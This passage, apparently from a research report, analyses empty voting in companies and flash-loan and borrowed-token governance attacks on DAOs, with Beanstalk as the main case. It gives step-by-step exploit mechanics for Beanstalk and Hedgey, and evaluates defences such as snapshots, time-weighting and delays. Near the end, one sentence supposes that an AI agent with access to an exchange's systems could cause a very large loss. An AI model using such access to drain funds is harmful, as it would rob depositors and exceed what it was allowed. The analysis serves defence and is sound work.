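A shareholder can also use borrowed votes to support a change it believes will help the company. Laxey Partners, a hedge fund, wanted the property company British Land to buy back shares and hand much of its portfolio to outside managers. British Land's *Clarification of Laxey Shareholding* (2002) disclosed that Laxey held 9.0% of the company's shares, including 8.0% borrowed in the week before the annual meeting, which gave it about nine times as many votes as its own shares carried.

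Laxey's three proposals failed anyway. According to British Land's *Recent events and news* (2002), the other shareholders who supported them held only 2.8% to 3.4% of the shares. Kay (2002), in *Investigation launched over British Land vote*, reported that three large institutions had lent the shares and that nobody had suggested they broke the law. The lenders apologized to British Land for the embarrassment.

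Laxey's own stake would have gained from a higher share price, so its interests were closer to other shareholders' than Perry's were at Mylan. Hu and Black note that such borrowing can help when shareholders are too dispersed to organize, but they don't say whether Laxey's plans were good for other shareholders.

### What a borrowed vote costs

Christoffersen and colleagues measured the market for votes using about a quarter of a million share loans that a large US custodian bank made between November 1998 and October 1999. On an average day, the bank had lent 0.22% of a company's shares. On record dates this rose to 0.275%. Short sellers had no special reason to borrow on those dates, so the researchers attribute the increase to voting.

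They estimated the price of a vote by comparing the cost of borrowing shares on the record date with the cost on surrounding days. Across 2,318 record dates, the difference averaged 0.64 basis points (0.0064%) at an annual rate. For $1 million of shares borrowed for one day, that is less than 30 cents. The full cost of borrowing them was about $8.

At $8 per million dollars of stock, a one-day loan of the Mylan shares that Perry voted would have cost about $4,000. But that average price is a poor guide to the cost of borrowing so large a block. The record-date increase was 0.055% of a company's shares, and Perry's block was about 180 times as large.

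Christoffersen and colleagues think shareholders give votes away because they do not know how to use them. If everyone wants the company to do well but some people know more about a proposal, all shareholders benefit when votes move to the better informed. The trading data fit this explanation. More votes changed hands in companies whose shares had wide gaps between buying and selling prices, a common sign that some traders know more than others. Trading was also heavier when companies had performed badly, especially if the vote was close. In the UK, trading was lighter when an advisory service had warned that a proposal broke governance standards, perhaps because shareholders learned from the warning how to vote.

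Hu and Black see a danger in cheap votes because a single vote is worth little to its owner, while a majority can be worth a great deal. Speit and Voss (2020) model this danger in *Shareholder Votes on Sale*. In their model, a hostile investor buys votes for almost nothing, even though every shareholder knows what the investor intends.

Suppose 900 shareholders with one vote each would gain $10 apiece from a reform that needs a two-thirds majority. Each thinks their vote has a 1% chance of deciding the result, so they expect to lose 10 cents on average by selling it. A hostile investor who offers 11 cents per vote can buy the 301 votes needed to block the reform for about $33, and the shareholders together lose the $9,000 they would have gained.

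A price near zero is therefore consistent with both accounts. The trading patterns favor Christoffersen and colleagues' account for ordinary votes, but only 88 of the roughly 1,800 non-routine proposals in their data were close, and a vote has little value when the result is not in doubt. *The Distribution of Voting Rights to Shareholders* (2022) found that share prices fall and trading surges once buying a share no longer brings the vote, most of all before controversial decisions. Some investors apparently pay for votes that matter, and those rare contests are more relevant to setting a bond than the average vote is.

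Nobody knows how common harmful empty voting is, because much of it goes undisclosed. Hu and Black collected more than 25 known or rumored cases in which votes were separated from ownership, including some of hidden ownership. Scott (2007) reported that the law professor Jill Fisch was skeptical because empty voting works only when the result binds the company, as in mergers and board elections, and most shareholder votes are advisory.

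### Legal remedies

Hu and Black mainly proposed disclosure. US rules at the time required large shareholders to report voting power but often left out swaps and share loans, so Hu and Black recommended a single set of rules covering both votes and economic interests. Hong Kong and the UK had already extended disclosure to some economic interests. Speit and Voss think disclosure is not enough, because their hostile investor succeeds without hiding anything. They would bar anyone who acquires votes this way from voting, and would replace supermajority requirements with simple majorities, which are harder to block.

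In the UK, the record date can be no more than 48 hours before the meeting, which leaves little time to sell the shares and still vote. But UK companies announce the date and the proposals in advance, so investors know when to borrow. According to *The Distribution of Voting Rights to Shareholders*, US companies reveal the record date only after it has passed in 91% of cases, which makes borrowing for the vote harder to plan. The same study found that the New York Stock Exchange sells unpublished record dates to selected investors.

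The US also restricts borrowing shares. The Federal Reserve's Regulation T requires many borrowers to have a permitted purpose, such as a short sale, and voting is not one. However, brokers with many retail customers are exempt, and the UK has no such rule.

Lenders could prevent much of the practice by recalling their shares before the record date, as standard loans allow. Aggarwal, Saffi and Sturgess concluded that institutions value their votes and use them to influence companies. But Christoffersen and colleagues cite an earlier survey of large institutions in which 70% said they rarely or never recalled shares just to vote.

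Delaware, whose law governs many US companies, once prohibited shareholders from selling votes separately from shares. A Delaware court relaxed this rule in *Schreiber v. Carney* (1982), and such a sale is now lawful if it has a proper purpose and is fair. Hu and Black explain that this test rarely applies to empty voting by outside investors. A fund that buys shares and hedges them still owns the shares, so there is no sale of votes for a court to review.

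Masimo, a medical technology company, has sued for a stronger remedy than a fine for late disclosure. According to its complaint (2024), the investment firm RTW raised its stake in Masimo from 2.8% to 9.9% before a record date in June 2024, offset the increase with short sales, and then cut the stake. RTW allegedly did this to help Masimo's founder, Joe Kiani, keep his board seat. After the board moved the record date to August, RTW allegedly rebuilt the position. Kiani lost the election by a wide margin.

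Federal law makes shareholders with more than 10% of a company surrender profits from buying and selling its shares within six months. RTW stayed just below that level, but Masimo, now under new directors, argues that RTW and Kiani acted as a group with up to 19%. Bloomberg Government's *Kiani-Friendly Firm Fires Back at Masimo Voting Claims* (2024) reported that RTW called the claim "a public relations stunt". Masimo dropped Kiani from the case in August 2025. In *Masimo Dismisses “Empty Voting” Conspiracy Claim Against Joe Kiani*, his lawyers at Hueston Hennigan maintain that RTW made its own decision to support him. Later that month, the Daily Journal's *Judge allows Masimo suit over claimed shareholder collusion scheme* (2025) reported that a federal judge had found Masimo's allegations sufficient for the claim against RTW to proceed, without deciding whether they were true.

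### Why borrowed votes are harder to use in companies

A flash loan ends too soon to give the borrower a vote in a company, because voters have to hold their shares on the record date. Even for a one-day share loan, the borrower must post cash worth slightly more than the shares or find a broker willing to supply it. The cost is low for a fund with good credit, but someone with $1,000 could not borrow 8% of a large company.

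The investor also depends on firms that know the investor's identity and can refuse to cooperate. In 2006, the hedge fund Pershing Square had exposure to Sears Canada through swaps and wanted to vote against a buyout of the company. It could not get the shares from the bank that held them, which was by then helping the buyer. Ontario's securities regulator later stopped that bank and another from voting their shares because the buyer had in effect paid for their support. The buyout narrowly failed.

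Winning the vote does not pay the investor immediately either. Perry still had to wait for two companies to complete a merger, and the wait gave the activist, journalists and eventually the SEC time to discover its position.

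## Borrowed votes in token governance

In the United States, weeks usually pass between the day an investor must hold shares and the day shareholders vote. Each protocol governed by token votes has its own timetable. If a protocol counts votes on request and acts on the result immediately, a borrower can win with tokens held only for the length of a flash loan.

### From proposal to execution

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that runs a project and its treasury through votes on a blockchain. A typical vote has four steps, as Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) describe in *SoK: Attacks on DAOs*, a survey of governance attacks:

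1. A holder with enough tokens submits a proposal, written as code.
2. After a delay, the protocol takes a snapshot, a record of how many tokens each account holds.
3. Holders vote for several days, and the snapshot determines how many votes each has.
4. If the proposal wins a majority and reaches the quorum, its code runs, in some DAOs after a further delay called a timelock.

In the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues examined in March 2024, holders voted with an average of only 5% of all tokens, so an attacker may need far less than half the tokens to win a vote.

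Someone who borrows tokens to pass a harmful proposal is an empty voter, because the lender bears any fall in the token's price. A flash loan can help such a voter only if the protocol counts votes without waiting for a snapshot of token balances. If the proposal's code also runs in the same transaction as the vote, nobody has time to react, and the attacker can repay the loan with what the proposal pays out.

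### How Beanstalk gave out votes

Beanstalk issued Beans, tokens meant to trade at $1. No reserve backed them, so a Bean was worth only what buyers in the exchange pools would pay.

Users received votes, called Stalk, by depositing Beans or shares in certain exchange pools. There was no fixed number of votes. According to Beanstalk DAO's *Disclosures*, a larger deposit always brings more Stalk, without limit. An attacker therefore did not have to find existing votes for sale. If other holders have V votes and a new deposit brings x, the depositor's share is

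x / (V + x),

which reaches two-thirds when x = 2V.

Beanstalk had two ways to pass a proposal. The ordinary route ran a proposal's code only after voting had closed, when a new deposit could no longer affect the result. The emergency route ran any proposal that was at least 24 hours old as soon as it had two-thirds of the votes. gmhacker.eth explains in *Hack Analysis* that only the emergency route was vulnerable to a flash loan, because it let someone vote and execute the proposal in the same transaction.

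### April 17, 2022

The attacker first deposited about 212,000 Beans, worth about $212,000, to get the 0.1% of votes needed to submit a proposal. On April 16 they submitted two. Proposal 18 would send Beanstalk's assets to the attacker, and proposal 19 would donate $250,000 worth of Beans to Ukraine. At a Beanstalk town hall after the attack, the developers said they had found the proposals odd but thought both were for the same donation.

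A little over 24 hours later, the attacker carried out the rest in one transaction. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* gives the amounts:

1. The attacker borrowed $1 billion in three dollar-linked tokens from Aave, and smaller amounts of Beans and LUSD, another dollar-linked token, from two exchanges.
2. They put the borrowed tokens into exchange pools that traded Beans, and received about 854 million pool shares.
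3. They deposited the shares with Beanstalk, which gave them more than 78% of the votes.
4. They triggered the emergency route. Proposal 18 ran and sent them everything on deposit, including the shares they had just put in.
5. They exchanged the shares for the tokens in the pools, repaid the loans and converted most of what remained into 24,830 ETH, worth about $76 million.

Halborn, a security firm, puts the attacker's share of the votes at 79%. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Since 212,000 Beans were enough for 0.1% of the votes, the existing votes corresponded to deposits of at most about 212 million Beans. If Beanstalk counted each pool share as about one Bean, the attacker's 854 million shares carried about 80% of the votes. Two-thirds would have required only about 424 million shares, so the attacker borrowed roughly twice as much as necessary. The extra votes gained the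 attacker nothing, since two-thirds was already enough to pass a proposal that took everything.

The attacker paid Aave's 0.09% fee, $900,000, out of the proceeds. The only large sum they had to supply themselves was the $212,000 deposit, and they kept about 360 times that amount.

### Why depositors lost $182 million and the attacker kept $76 million

Reports of the attack give two very different totals. CertiK's amounts account for the difference once the attacker's own deposit is subtracted. The table values Beans and pool shares at $1 each and ETH at CertiK's price of $3,051.

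| Taken from other depositors | Value |
|---|---|
| Shares in the pool of Beans and three dollar-linked tokens | $79.2 million |
| Shares in the pool of Beans and LUSD | $1.6 million |
| A share of the pool of Beans and ETH | $65.7 million |
| Beans | $36.1 million |
| Total | $182.6 million |

More than half of this value was in Beans, held directly or as part of the pools. The attacker could turn the other assets into ETH, but emptying the pools removed almost everything a Bean could be sold for. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reported that the price fell 90%. The developers gave the same explanation at the town hall, saying that only the larger figure includes Beans, at their value before the attack. The gap of about $106 million is close to the value of the whole supply, which they put at about 108 million Beans.

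The attacker's contract still held about 36 million Beans. CertiK at one point values the attacker's assets at $112 million by counting these Beans at $1 each, but nobody could have sold them at that price. In Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the development team said it had destroyed them. The better estimate of the gain is therefore $76 million, and this is the figure that matters for deterrence. A bond meant to compensate depositors as well would have had to be more than twice that amount.

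The team offered to let the attacker keep 10% of the money as a reward for returning the rest (Fortune, 2022). The attacker had already begun moving the ETH through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where funds came from.

### Warnings and the dispute over the audit

Users had raised the danger at least twice. The Verge's *Beanstalk founders dismissed concerns about governance attacks before losing $182 million* reports that on February 12, a user wrote in Beanstalk's chat that the rules did not seem to account for flash loan attacks on governance. The developers replied that such manipulation was not a concern until Stalk was "liquid", meaning tradable. They overlooked that anyone could create new Stalk by depositing borrowed assets. On April 12, five days before the attack, another user asked why the protocol was not susceptible to flash loans. A developer's reply addressed price manipulation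 but not votes.

The developers and their auditor, Omniscia, disagreed about who had missed the flaw. On April 2, Beanstalk Farms' *Omniscia Audit of Beanstalk Completed* (2022) had announced an audit of the code up to BIP-7, the seventh of Beanstalk's improvement proposals. Omniscia (2022) had concluded that "no outstanding issues remain within the codebase". After the attack, according to CoinDesk's *Attacker Drains $182M From Beanstalk Stablecoin Protocol* (2022), Omniscia said that the vulnerability had entered the code after its audit. The developers answered that the emergency function had been in the code since launch and that Omniscia had reviewed it. Later proposals had only added some of the pool shares the attacker deposited.

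Omniscia's own summary mentions a discrepancy in the timing of rewards for proposals, so the audit covered at least part of the governance code. rekt.news' *Beanstalk* also notes that the report commented on the governance contract. If the developers are right about the emergency function, the auditor missed the basic flaw. But the newly accepted pool shares made that flaw much easier to exploit, since they let an attacker turn a billion borrowed dollars into votes. The developers made that change without a new audit, and after a user had warned them. Beanstalk Farms' *BFP-66* records that they later asked token holders to hire Halborn instead, using $200,000 of the money reserved for Omniscia.

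### A flash-loaned vote that took no money

Eighteen months earlier, B.Protocol, another DeFi project, had used a flash loan to pass a vote at MakerDAO. It wanted permission to read MakerDAO's price oracle. The Block's *MakerDAO issues warning after a flash loan is used* reported that B.Protocol submitted the proposal on October 23, 2020, and voted for it three days later with 13,000 borrowed MKR. MKR is MakerDAO's governance token, and the loan was worth about $7 million.

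B.Protocol's founder told CoinDesk that the team had been waiting for approval, had become curious whether a flash loan would work, and thought the proposal would probably have passed anyway. The only benefit to B.Protocol was access to the price data.

At MakerDAO, a new proposal passes once it has more MKR tokens behind it than the one in force, so B.Protocol needed the tokens only while the system registered the result. The change then had to wait 12 hours before taking effect. An attacker trying to steal money this way could have repaid the loan by returning the same MKR within the transaction, without needing the proceeds of the theft. The theft would then have depended only on nobody stopping the proposal during the wait.

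MakerDAO responded with an urgent vote to lengthen the delay to 72 hours. CoinDesk explained that this would give holders time to review and veto an unfair result. The same vote would disable two tools for freezing the oracle and the liquidation system in an emergency. These tools were dangerous because they skipped the delay, according to the governance call notes *G&R #116 Snippet*. MakerDAO therefore gave up some of its ability to react quickly to other emergencies. In December it also replaced its voting contract (*Maker DsChief 1.2 Governance Security Update Requires MKR Holder Actions*, 2020).

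### Votes bought or borrowed for longer

Indexed Finance, a DAO for managing portfolios, faced two takeover attempts in one week, neither of which used a flash loan. Interest in the project had faded after an earlier hack, but its treasury still held valuable tokens. On November 16, 2023, an attacker bought governance tokens, proposed giving themselves control of the treasury, voted, and sold the tokens before voting ended, all within ten hours. A founder called on users to vote against the proposal, and they narrowly defeated it.

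Fearing another attempt, the users proposed moving the treasury to an address that nobody could control, which would destroy it. A second attacker then bought more tokens than the first and made a similar takeover proposal. This time there were too few opposing votes to defeat it. But the users' proposal was a day older and would take effect first, and the attacker had bought the tokens too late to vote on it. Since neither side wanted to lose the treasury, they negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions. The attacker withdrew the proposal for about $10,000.

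Both attackers could buy a large block of votes cheaply because few people still cared about the project. In another nearly abandoned DAO, Synthetify, an attacker bought more tokens than the three largest holders had, then submitted over 20 meaningless proposals in two months to check whether anyone was watching. Nobody else voted, and the attacker then hid the theft in a later proposal and took about $230,000.

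Large holders can also make repeated attempts to pass a proposal in an active DAO. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *RaveDAO accused of pump-and-dump as token crashes 98%* also covers a proposal at Compound by a large holder known as Humpy, which sought about $24 million in tokens for a group Humpy led. It narrowly passed on the third attempt. Critics called it a governance attack, but it used Compound's normal voting process.

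Feichtinger and colleagues report allegations that the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun took out an ordinary loan of MKR in early 2022 to influence a MakerDAO vote, then, after others noticed, returned the tokens without voting. A similar attempt at Compound, also attributed to Sun, failed a few days later.

Some services rent out a token's votes without lending the token itself. At Paladin Lending, holders deposit tokens in a pool, and a borrower pays a fee to use their votes for a time. The borrower never controls the tokens, so the service needs no collateral. Someone with little money could therefore keep borrowed votes for much longer than a flash loan would allow. But when Feichtinger and colleagues examined Paladin, it had too few tokens available for an attack that relied on it alone.

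### How often attackers used borrowed votes

The survey's dataset covers 28 incidents up to March 2024, including failed attempts and some possible accidents. In 14 of them, someone used control of a large block of tokens. Bribery or vote buying played a part in 4, 9 exploited voters' behavior or the websites they used, and 9 exploited flaws in code. The counts overlap because 8 incidents combined more than one method.

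The 14 cases include votes that people bought, borrowed or already held. The Beanstalk attack and the October 2020 MakerDAO vote used flash loans and succeeded, while the two attempts attributed to Sun used ordinary loans and failed. The attackers at Indexed Finance and Synthetify bought their tokens. For votes already held, the survey gives the example of an exchange that suddenly activated the votes on its customers' tokens, apparently by accident.

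Flash loans were therefore an uncommon way to gain votes, but the one used against Beanstalk led to by far the largest loss. The recorded damage for all 28 incidents is about $307 million, including $182 million for Beanstalk. These figures are not fully comparable, because the Beanstalk figure is the depositors' whole loss, while the Mango Markets figure is only the $47 million that Eisenberg kept after the settlement.

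The figures for the 26 DAOs suggest why quick purchases of a majority are rare. In all 26, Uniswap had fewer tokens available than holders had registered for voting, though in two it had more than the average number of votes cast. These figures understate what an attacker could buy because they leave out other exchanges.

### Snapshots and the overnight loan

A protocol can prevent voting with flash-loaned tokens by using a snapshot taken before voting starts, because the borrower has already returned the tokens by the time the protocol records balances. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* recommends this remedy and explains that without it, a protocol cannot distinguish a long-term holder from someone who has borrowed capital for thirty seconds.

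A snapshot of token balances does not stop an attacker from voting with tokens borrowed until after the snapshot. Suppose the holders of 50,000 tokens will vote against a proposal to empty a DAO's treasury, and the snapshot is due at midnight. An attacker who takes a flash loan of 60,000 tokens in the evening has none left at midnight and gets no votes. With a loan that lasts past midnight, the attacker would get 60,000 votes, more than the opponents have.

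Now suppose the attacker pledges $900,000 to a lending protocol at 11 p.m., borrows the 60,000 tokens, and returns them the next morning. The snapshot gives them 60,000 votes for the whole voting period, although they no longer hold any tokens. They win by 60,000 to 50,000. At 10% annual interest, a full day's loan costs about $164.

The interest would deter almost no one, but the attacker needs $900,000 of collateral overnight and cannot get it from a flash loan. A snapshot therefore stops attackers who lack money or longer-term credit, but a rich attacker can still borrow the votes very cheaply.

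### Counting how long people have held tokens

Wango, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Security and Liquidity*, propose using many snapshots instead of one. A holder's voting power is

w₁ × t₁ + w₂ × t₂ + … + wₙ × tₙ,

where t is the balance in each snapshot and w is the weight the DAO gives it. In the example, the DAO could use 30 daily snapshots and give each a weight of 1/30. The overnight loan would then bring only 2,000 votes. To get 60,000 votes from a single night, the attacker would have to borrow 1.8 million tokens, more than exist.

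| How votes are counted | 60,000 tokens held for one transaction | Held overnight | Held for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| One snapshot | 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Average of 30 daily snapshots | 0 | 2,000 | 60,000 |

An attacker could still borrow the tokens for 30 days. The interest would be about $4,900, which is small compared with a large treasury, but the loan would tie up the attacker's collateral for a month and give other holders time to notice.

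Wango and colleagues acknowledge that time-weighting gives newcomers little say and can leave too much power with early holders. It also offers little protection in a new DAO, where nobody has held tokens for long. Their voting rule is weak when few people vote. With a two-thirds requirement, a proposal passes if the votes for it are at least twice the votes against it, so even a small holding is enough if nobody votes against it. The Synthetify attacker, who waited two months and faced no opposition, could have won under this rule.

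Locking tokens is a stricter version of the same idea. At Curve, a large exchange, users lock tokens for up to four years to get votes. Locking more tokens, or locking them for longer, gives more votes, and voting power shrinks as the end of the lock approaches. A borrower who locks the tokens cannot return them on time, so an ordinary short loan no longer works. The borrower could abandon the collateral instead, but that would amount to buying the tokens at a high price. Wango and colleagues know of no successful flash loan attack on Curve's governance. However, locking also prevents honest voters from selling their tokens until the lock ends.

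None of these methods prevents an attacker from paying existing holders for their votes. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that representatives who vote with other people's tokens may be especially cheap to bribe, because they do not lose money when the token's price falls. But many are publicly known and would risk their reputations, and possibly prosecution, by taking a bribe.

### Delays, vetoes and spending limits

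Beanstalk's 24-hour delay came before the decisive vote, when other users could see only an odd proposal with hardly any support. If the delay had come after the vote, they would have seen that an unknown account had cast 79% of the votes for it. The attacker also couldn't have used the proposal's proceeds to repay the flash loans, so they would have needed another way to get the borrowed deposit back in the same transaction.

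A delay after the vote helps only if someone is watching and can stop the proposal. In some DAOs, a guardian, usually one account or a small group, can cancel proposals. A guardian can block an attack even after the attacker has won a majority, but can also block proposals that most holders want.

Beanstalk chose this kind of protection after the attack. Holders now vote outside the blockchain, and changes to the contract need signatures from five of nine people. The signers are supposed to carry out the result unless an attacker has distorted the vote, but Beanstalk DAO acknowledges that nothing guarantees they will. The developers selected the other signers, all of whom are anonymous. Beanstalk DAO also warns that someone with enough capital could still buy a large share of the votes.

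Feichtinger and colleagues suggest another limit, a cap on how much of the treasury any one proposal can spend. In the earlier example, the attacker with 60,000 votes would still win, but a 1% cap on a $10 million treasury would limit the first payment to $100,000. To take more, the attacker would have to pass further proposals, and by then the other holders would know about the attack.

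## Attacker capital and extracted value in the data

The Beanstalk attacker kept about 360 times what they had put in, while Eisenberg came away from Mango with roughly seven to ten times what he had put in. Researchers and security firms have collected data on hundreds of other attacks, but most of them recorded only the victims' losses, which aren't enough to show whether gains are generally related to the attacker's own money.

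### Four amounts and the ratios between them

An attacker's own capital, such as the $212,000 deposit at Beanstalk, can be far less than their wealth. Borrowed capital is credit supplied for the attack by lenders other than the victim. Eisenberg's $114 million loan from Mango does not count as borrowed capital, because it was the proceeds of the attack. The first bZx attack is harder to classify, because the money that drove up the price of WBTC came from the victims, bZx's lenders.

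Gain is what the attacker keeps after costs, before returning any of it in a settlement. Loss is what the attack costs everyone else.

A bond proportional to an agent's wealth works only if the ratio of the agent's gain to its own capital has a ceiling. The designer needs to know the maximum ratio, and the average is little help. If one attacker gains 360 times their deposit, a bond of ten times wealth fails, even if a hundred other attackers only double their money.

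Most datasets contain losses, so a designer who knows the typical ratio of attacker gain to loss can use it to estimate gains.

The ratio of gain to borrowed capital is much less informative. Coinage's *How Crypto 'Flash Loans' Are Making (And Losing) People Millions* mentions a bot that borrowed $200 million to make a $3 profit.

None of these ratios measures how much more the same attacker would have gained with more capital. That requires rerunning the attack with different amounts of capital, as Qin and colleagues did for bZx, where more would have added nothing. Nobody has done this on the scale of hundreds of attacks.

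### Seventy-two flash loan attacks

For "Flash in the pan" (*Journal of Financial Crime*, 2026), Tim Hall and Remo Stieger scanned 20.63 billion transactions on seven blockchains, according to Chowdhary (2026) in *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits*. Between February 2020 and July 2024, they found 72 flash loan attacks, which cost $1.211 billion, and 254 successful DeFi attacks of all kinds, which cost $6.568 billion.

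Flash loan attacks made up 28% of the attacks but 18% of the losses. They cost $16.8 million on average, compared with $29.4 million for the other 182 attacks. The two groups probably exploited different weaknesses, so this difference doesn't mean that flash loans make attacks smaller. For example, someone who steals an account's private key, the secret code that controls it, can take everything in the account without borrowing or trading.

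The average also doesn't represent most of the attacks, which caused losses ranging from $80,000 to $197 million. Attacks that cost $10 million or more accounted for over 88% of the total losses. The largest was evidently the attack on Euler. That attack and a $181 million governance attack, evidently the one on Beanstalk, together accounted for 31% of the total.

Hall and Stieger sorted the attacks into 14 types in two groups. In one group, attackers manipulated a price the protocol relied on, and in the other, they exploited a flaw in its logic. Logic flaws accounted for 28% of flash loan losses up to January 2022 and 55% after that.

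Much of this change may come from Euler alone. *Protecting DeFi Platforms against Non-Price Flash Loan Attacks* (Alhaidari, Palanisamy and Krishnamurthy, 2025) classes the 2023 Euler attack as one that did not depend on moving a price. If the $1.211 billion in losses was split evenly between the two periods, excluding Euler would reduce the later period's share from 55% to about 33%. The share without Euler could not exceed about 46%, however the losses were divided.

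Hall and Stieger also found that losses exceeded 0.5% of the value of all flash loans in only one six-month period, and they call the attacks significant "but not existential". The ratio of losses to borrowing could help a regulator decide whether flash lending does more harm than good. It is almost no help in sizing a bond, because most of the borrowing is for harmless purposes such as arbitrage. If arbitrage doubled, the ratio would fall by nearly half, but an attacker could still take as much as before.

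### Using a loan and needing one

A dataset can record that an attacker used a flash loan, but not whether they needed it. The attack on Hedgey Finance in April 2024 illustrates the difference. Hedgey held tokens for other projects and distributed them to those projects' users. Alhaidari and colleagues describe the attack as follows:

1. The attacker took a flash loan and deposited the money with Hedgey to set up a distribution campaign.
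2. Hedgey's contract gave the attacker permission to spend an amount equal to the deposit.
3. The attacker canceled the campaign and got the deposit back, but the contract did not withdraw the permission.
4. The attacker repaid the loan and used the permission to take nearly $2 million of other people's tokens.

Hedgey lost about $44.7 million in total. Each borrowed dollar gave the attacker permission to take one dollar, but a large gain did not in principle require a loan. An attacker with $1,000 could have taken $1,000, deposited $2,000, taken another $2,000, and so on, reaching just over $2 million after 11 rounds. No price moved against the attacker, so repeating the steps would have cost only fees. The flash loan saved time and reduced the risk that someone would notice before the attacker had finished.

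At bZx and Cream, by contrast, the attackers needed a large sum all at once. A count of flash loan attacks includes both kinds, so it overstates how many required credit.

### Why the counts disagree

*SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks*, an earlier survey by Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022), covered 181 incidents on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain from April 2018 to April 2022, with losses of at least $3.24 billion. Manipulation of an on-chain price oracle was the most common type, at 15% of incidents, while governance attacks made up 2%. For each incident, the researchers recorded details such as the reported loss, the value the protocol held beforehand and the fall in its token's price, but not the attacker's own capital or net gain.

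They did find that more valuable protocols tended to suffer more harm, measured as the loss combined with the fall in the token's price. This fits the idea that the target's size determines what an attacker can take. But the statistical model did not include the attacker's money, so the results don't show whether that mattered too. The researchers also warn that their sample was small.

They also report that 56% of the attacks were not atomic, meaning that the attacker put a contract on the blockchain in one transaction and used it in a later one. The later transaction could still have included a flash loan.

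More recent data seem to show that flash loan attacks have almost disappeared. *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard*, the security company Immunefi's analysis of 460 incidents from 2020 to 2025, attributes 54% of DeFi losses in 2020 to flash loan attacks, and under 1% in 2025. Immunefi explains the decline by better price oracles and protocols designed with this kind of manipulation in mind.

The 2025 figure cannot include every attack that used a flash loan. Total DeFi losses that year were $680 million, so 1% would be $6.8 million. Bunni, a decentralized exchange, lost more than that ($8.4 million) in what Chowdhary calls a flash loan exploit. Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, lost $223 million, about a third of the year's losses, in an attack that also used flash-borrowed money.

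Immunefi probably classed both as flaws in protocol logic, a category that made up 89% of losses in 2025. Hall and Stieger count such an attack as a flash loan attack if the attacker used a flash loan. Better oracles may well have made price manipulation rarer, but the fall to under 1% does not mean that attackers stopped borrowing. According to BlockEden.xyz's *OWASP 2026*, the security foundation OWASP's list of the ten main smart contract risks for 2026 has a separate category for attacks that flash loans make easier, which suggests that OWASP saw a continuing problem.

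Other counts differ too. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *FlashShield*, give 135 reported flash loan attacks by November 2025, almost twice Hall and Stieger's total from 16 months earlier. Alhaidari and colleagues put all flash loan losses at over $968 million, about 20% less than Hall and Stieger's figure. The *2024 Q2H1 Hack3d Report* combines price manipulation and flash loan attacks in one category, so it would include a trader who manipulated a price with their own money. It attributes $24.3 million of the second quarter's roughly $688 million in losses to this category, and $434 million to phishing.

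The size of a typical attack depends on how many small attacks a dataset includes. Immunefi gives a median loss of $1.5 million for 2025, down from $6 million in 2022. Complexity Science Hub's *Criminal activities cause losses of $30 billion in the crypto sector* gives a median of about $356,000 for 2017 to 2022, with losses ranging from $158 to $3.6 billion. Neither median is a sensible basis for a bond, since half the attacks in each dataset caused larger losses.

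### Attacks since July 2024

Hall and Stieger's data end in July 2024. Some later attackers borrowed, but the two largest DeFi thefts of 2026 depended on other methods.

The protocol Penpie lost $27 million in September 2024 to an attacker who exploited reentrancy, which means calling a contract again before it has finished updating its records. Zealynx's *Flash loan attacks* says that borrowed tokens were decisive. The Cetus attack in May 2025 started from an overflow, an arithmetic error in which a result is too large for the program to store correctly. It counts as a flash loan attack because, according to Zealynx, borrowed money made the error profitable.

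Bunni's attacker reportedly borrowed 3 million USDT, a dollar-linked token, but the only source is BlockEden.xyz, a discussion forum. If the amount is right, Bunni's users lost 2.8 times what the attacker borrowed. Bunni closed in October 2025 because it could not afford to relaunch securely.

Balancer, the exchange that supplied the Hedgey attacker's flash loan, lost $128 million in 2025 through a flaw in its own code. The attack affected all six blockchains on which the code ran. Immunefi does not mention a loan. Copies of a flawed contract can increase an attacker's gain without extra capital, because the attacker can use the same method against each copy.

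Whale Alert's *DeFi losses hit $1.3 billion in 2026* (2026) gives the year's total up to early September. Two thefts account for about 44% of it, and both sources attribute them to North Korean hackers:

- KelpDAO lost about $292 million in April. The attackers took the money through a bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, which relied on a single verifier to confirm transfers.
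- Drift Protocol lost $285 million after a six-month operation to deceive people with access to it. The attackers also manipulated its governance and its price oracle.

Immunefi's descriptions of these thefts do not include a flash loan. The Drift attackers' large investment was six months of work, which does not appear in any account balance. At KelpDAO, credit was involved after the theft, which left Aave, a different protocol, with up to $230 million in loans that their collateral no longer covered. This bad debt put Aave's depositors at risk too.

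The confirmed flash loan attacks of 2026 were much smaller. In October, an attacker took about $1.01 million from a vault on the Avalanche blockchain by using a flash loan to inflate the value of the vault's shares and then redeeming them (EconoTimes, *Avalanche Tranche Vault Loses About $1.01 Million in USD Coin (USDC)*, 2026). The Hydration attacker did not need a loan to move a price because they forged one.

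The theft at the exchange Binance, which Davidson College's *The $6 Billion Weak Link* (2026) puts at $6.3 billion, was much larger than any of these. It was more than five times the total loss from all 72 flash loan attacks in Hall and Stieger's study. Studies of DeFi normally exclude Binance because it is a company that holds its customers' assets. An AI agent with access to such a company's systems might be able to cause a very large loss without borrowing anything.

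### Recorded losses and actual gains

A recorded loss can be much larger than the attacker's gain. *Security Analysis of DeFi* (2022) lists seven flash loan attacks with one dollar amount for each. The largest is $200 million, for the May 2021 attack on PancakeBunny, a protocol that invested users' deposits. Zhou and colleagues put the attacker's profit at $45 million. A bond based on the $200 million figure would be more than four times as large as deterrence required.

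Beanstalk appears in the same list at $182 million, though the attacker kept $76 million. Using the smaller figure would reduce the total for all 72 attacks in Hall and Stieger's study by about 9%.

Part of the difference between attackers' gains and victims' losses goes to other traders. Of the 18 attacks that Zhou and colleagues traced to Flashbots, a service for submitting transactions privately, 6 appear to have involved arbitrage bots that profited from the attacker's poor choices. In other cases, the attacker cannot get all the money out. The attacker who targeted the exchange Platypus created 41.7 million unauthorized tokens, and the platform lost $8.5 million. Alhaidari and colleagues report that the companies behind two dollar-linked tokens helped recover some of the loss, while the attacker moved $2.4 million out of reach.

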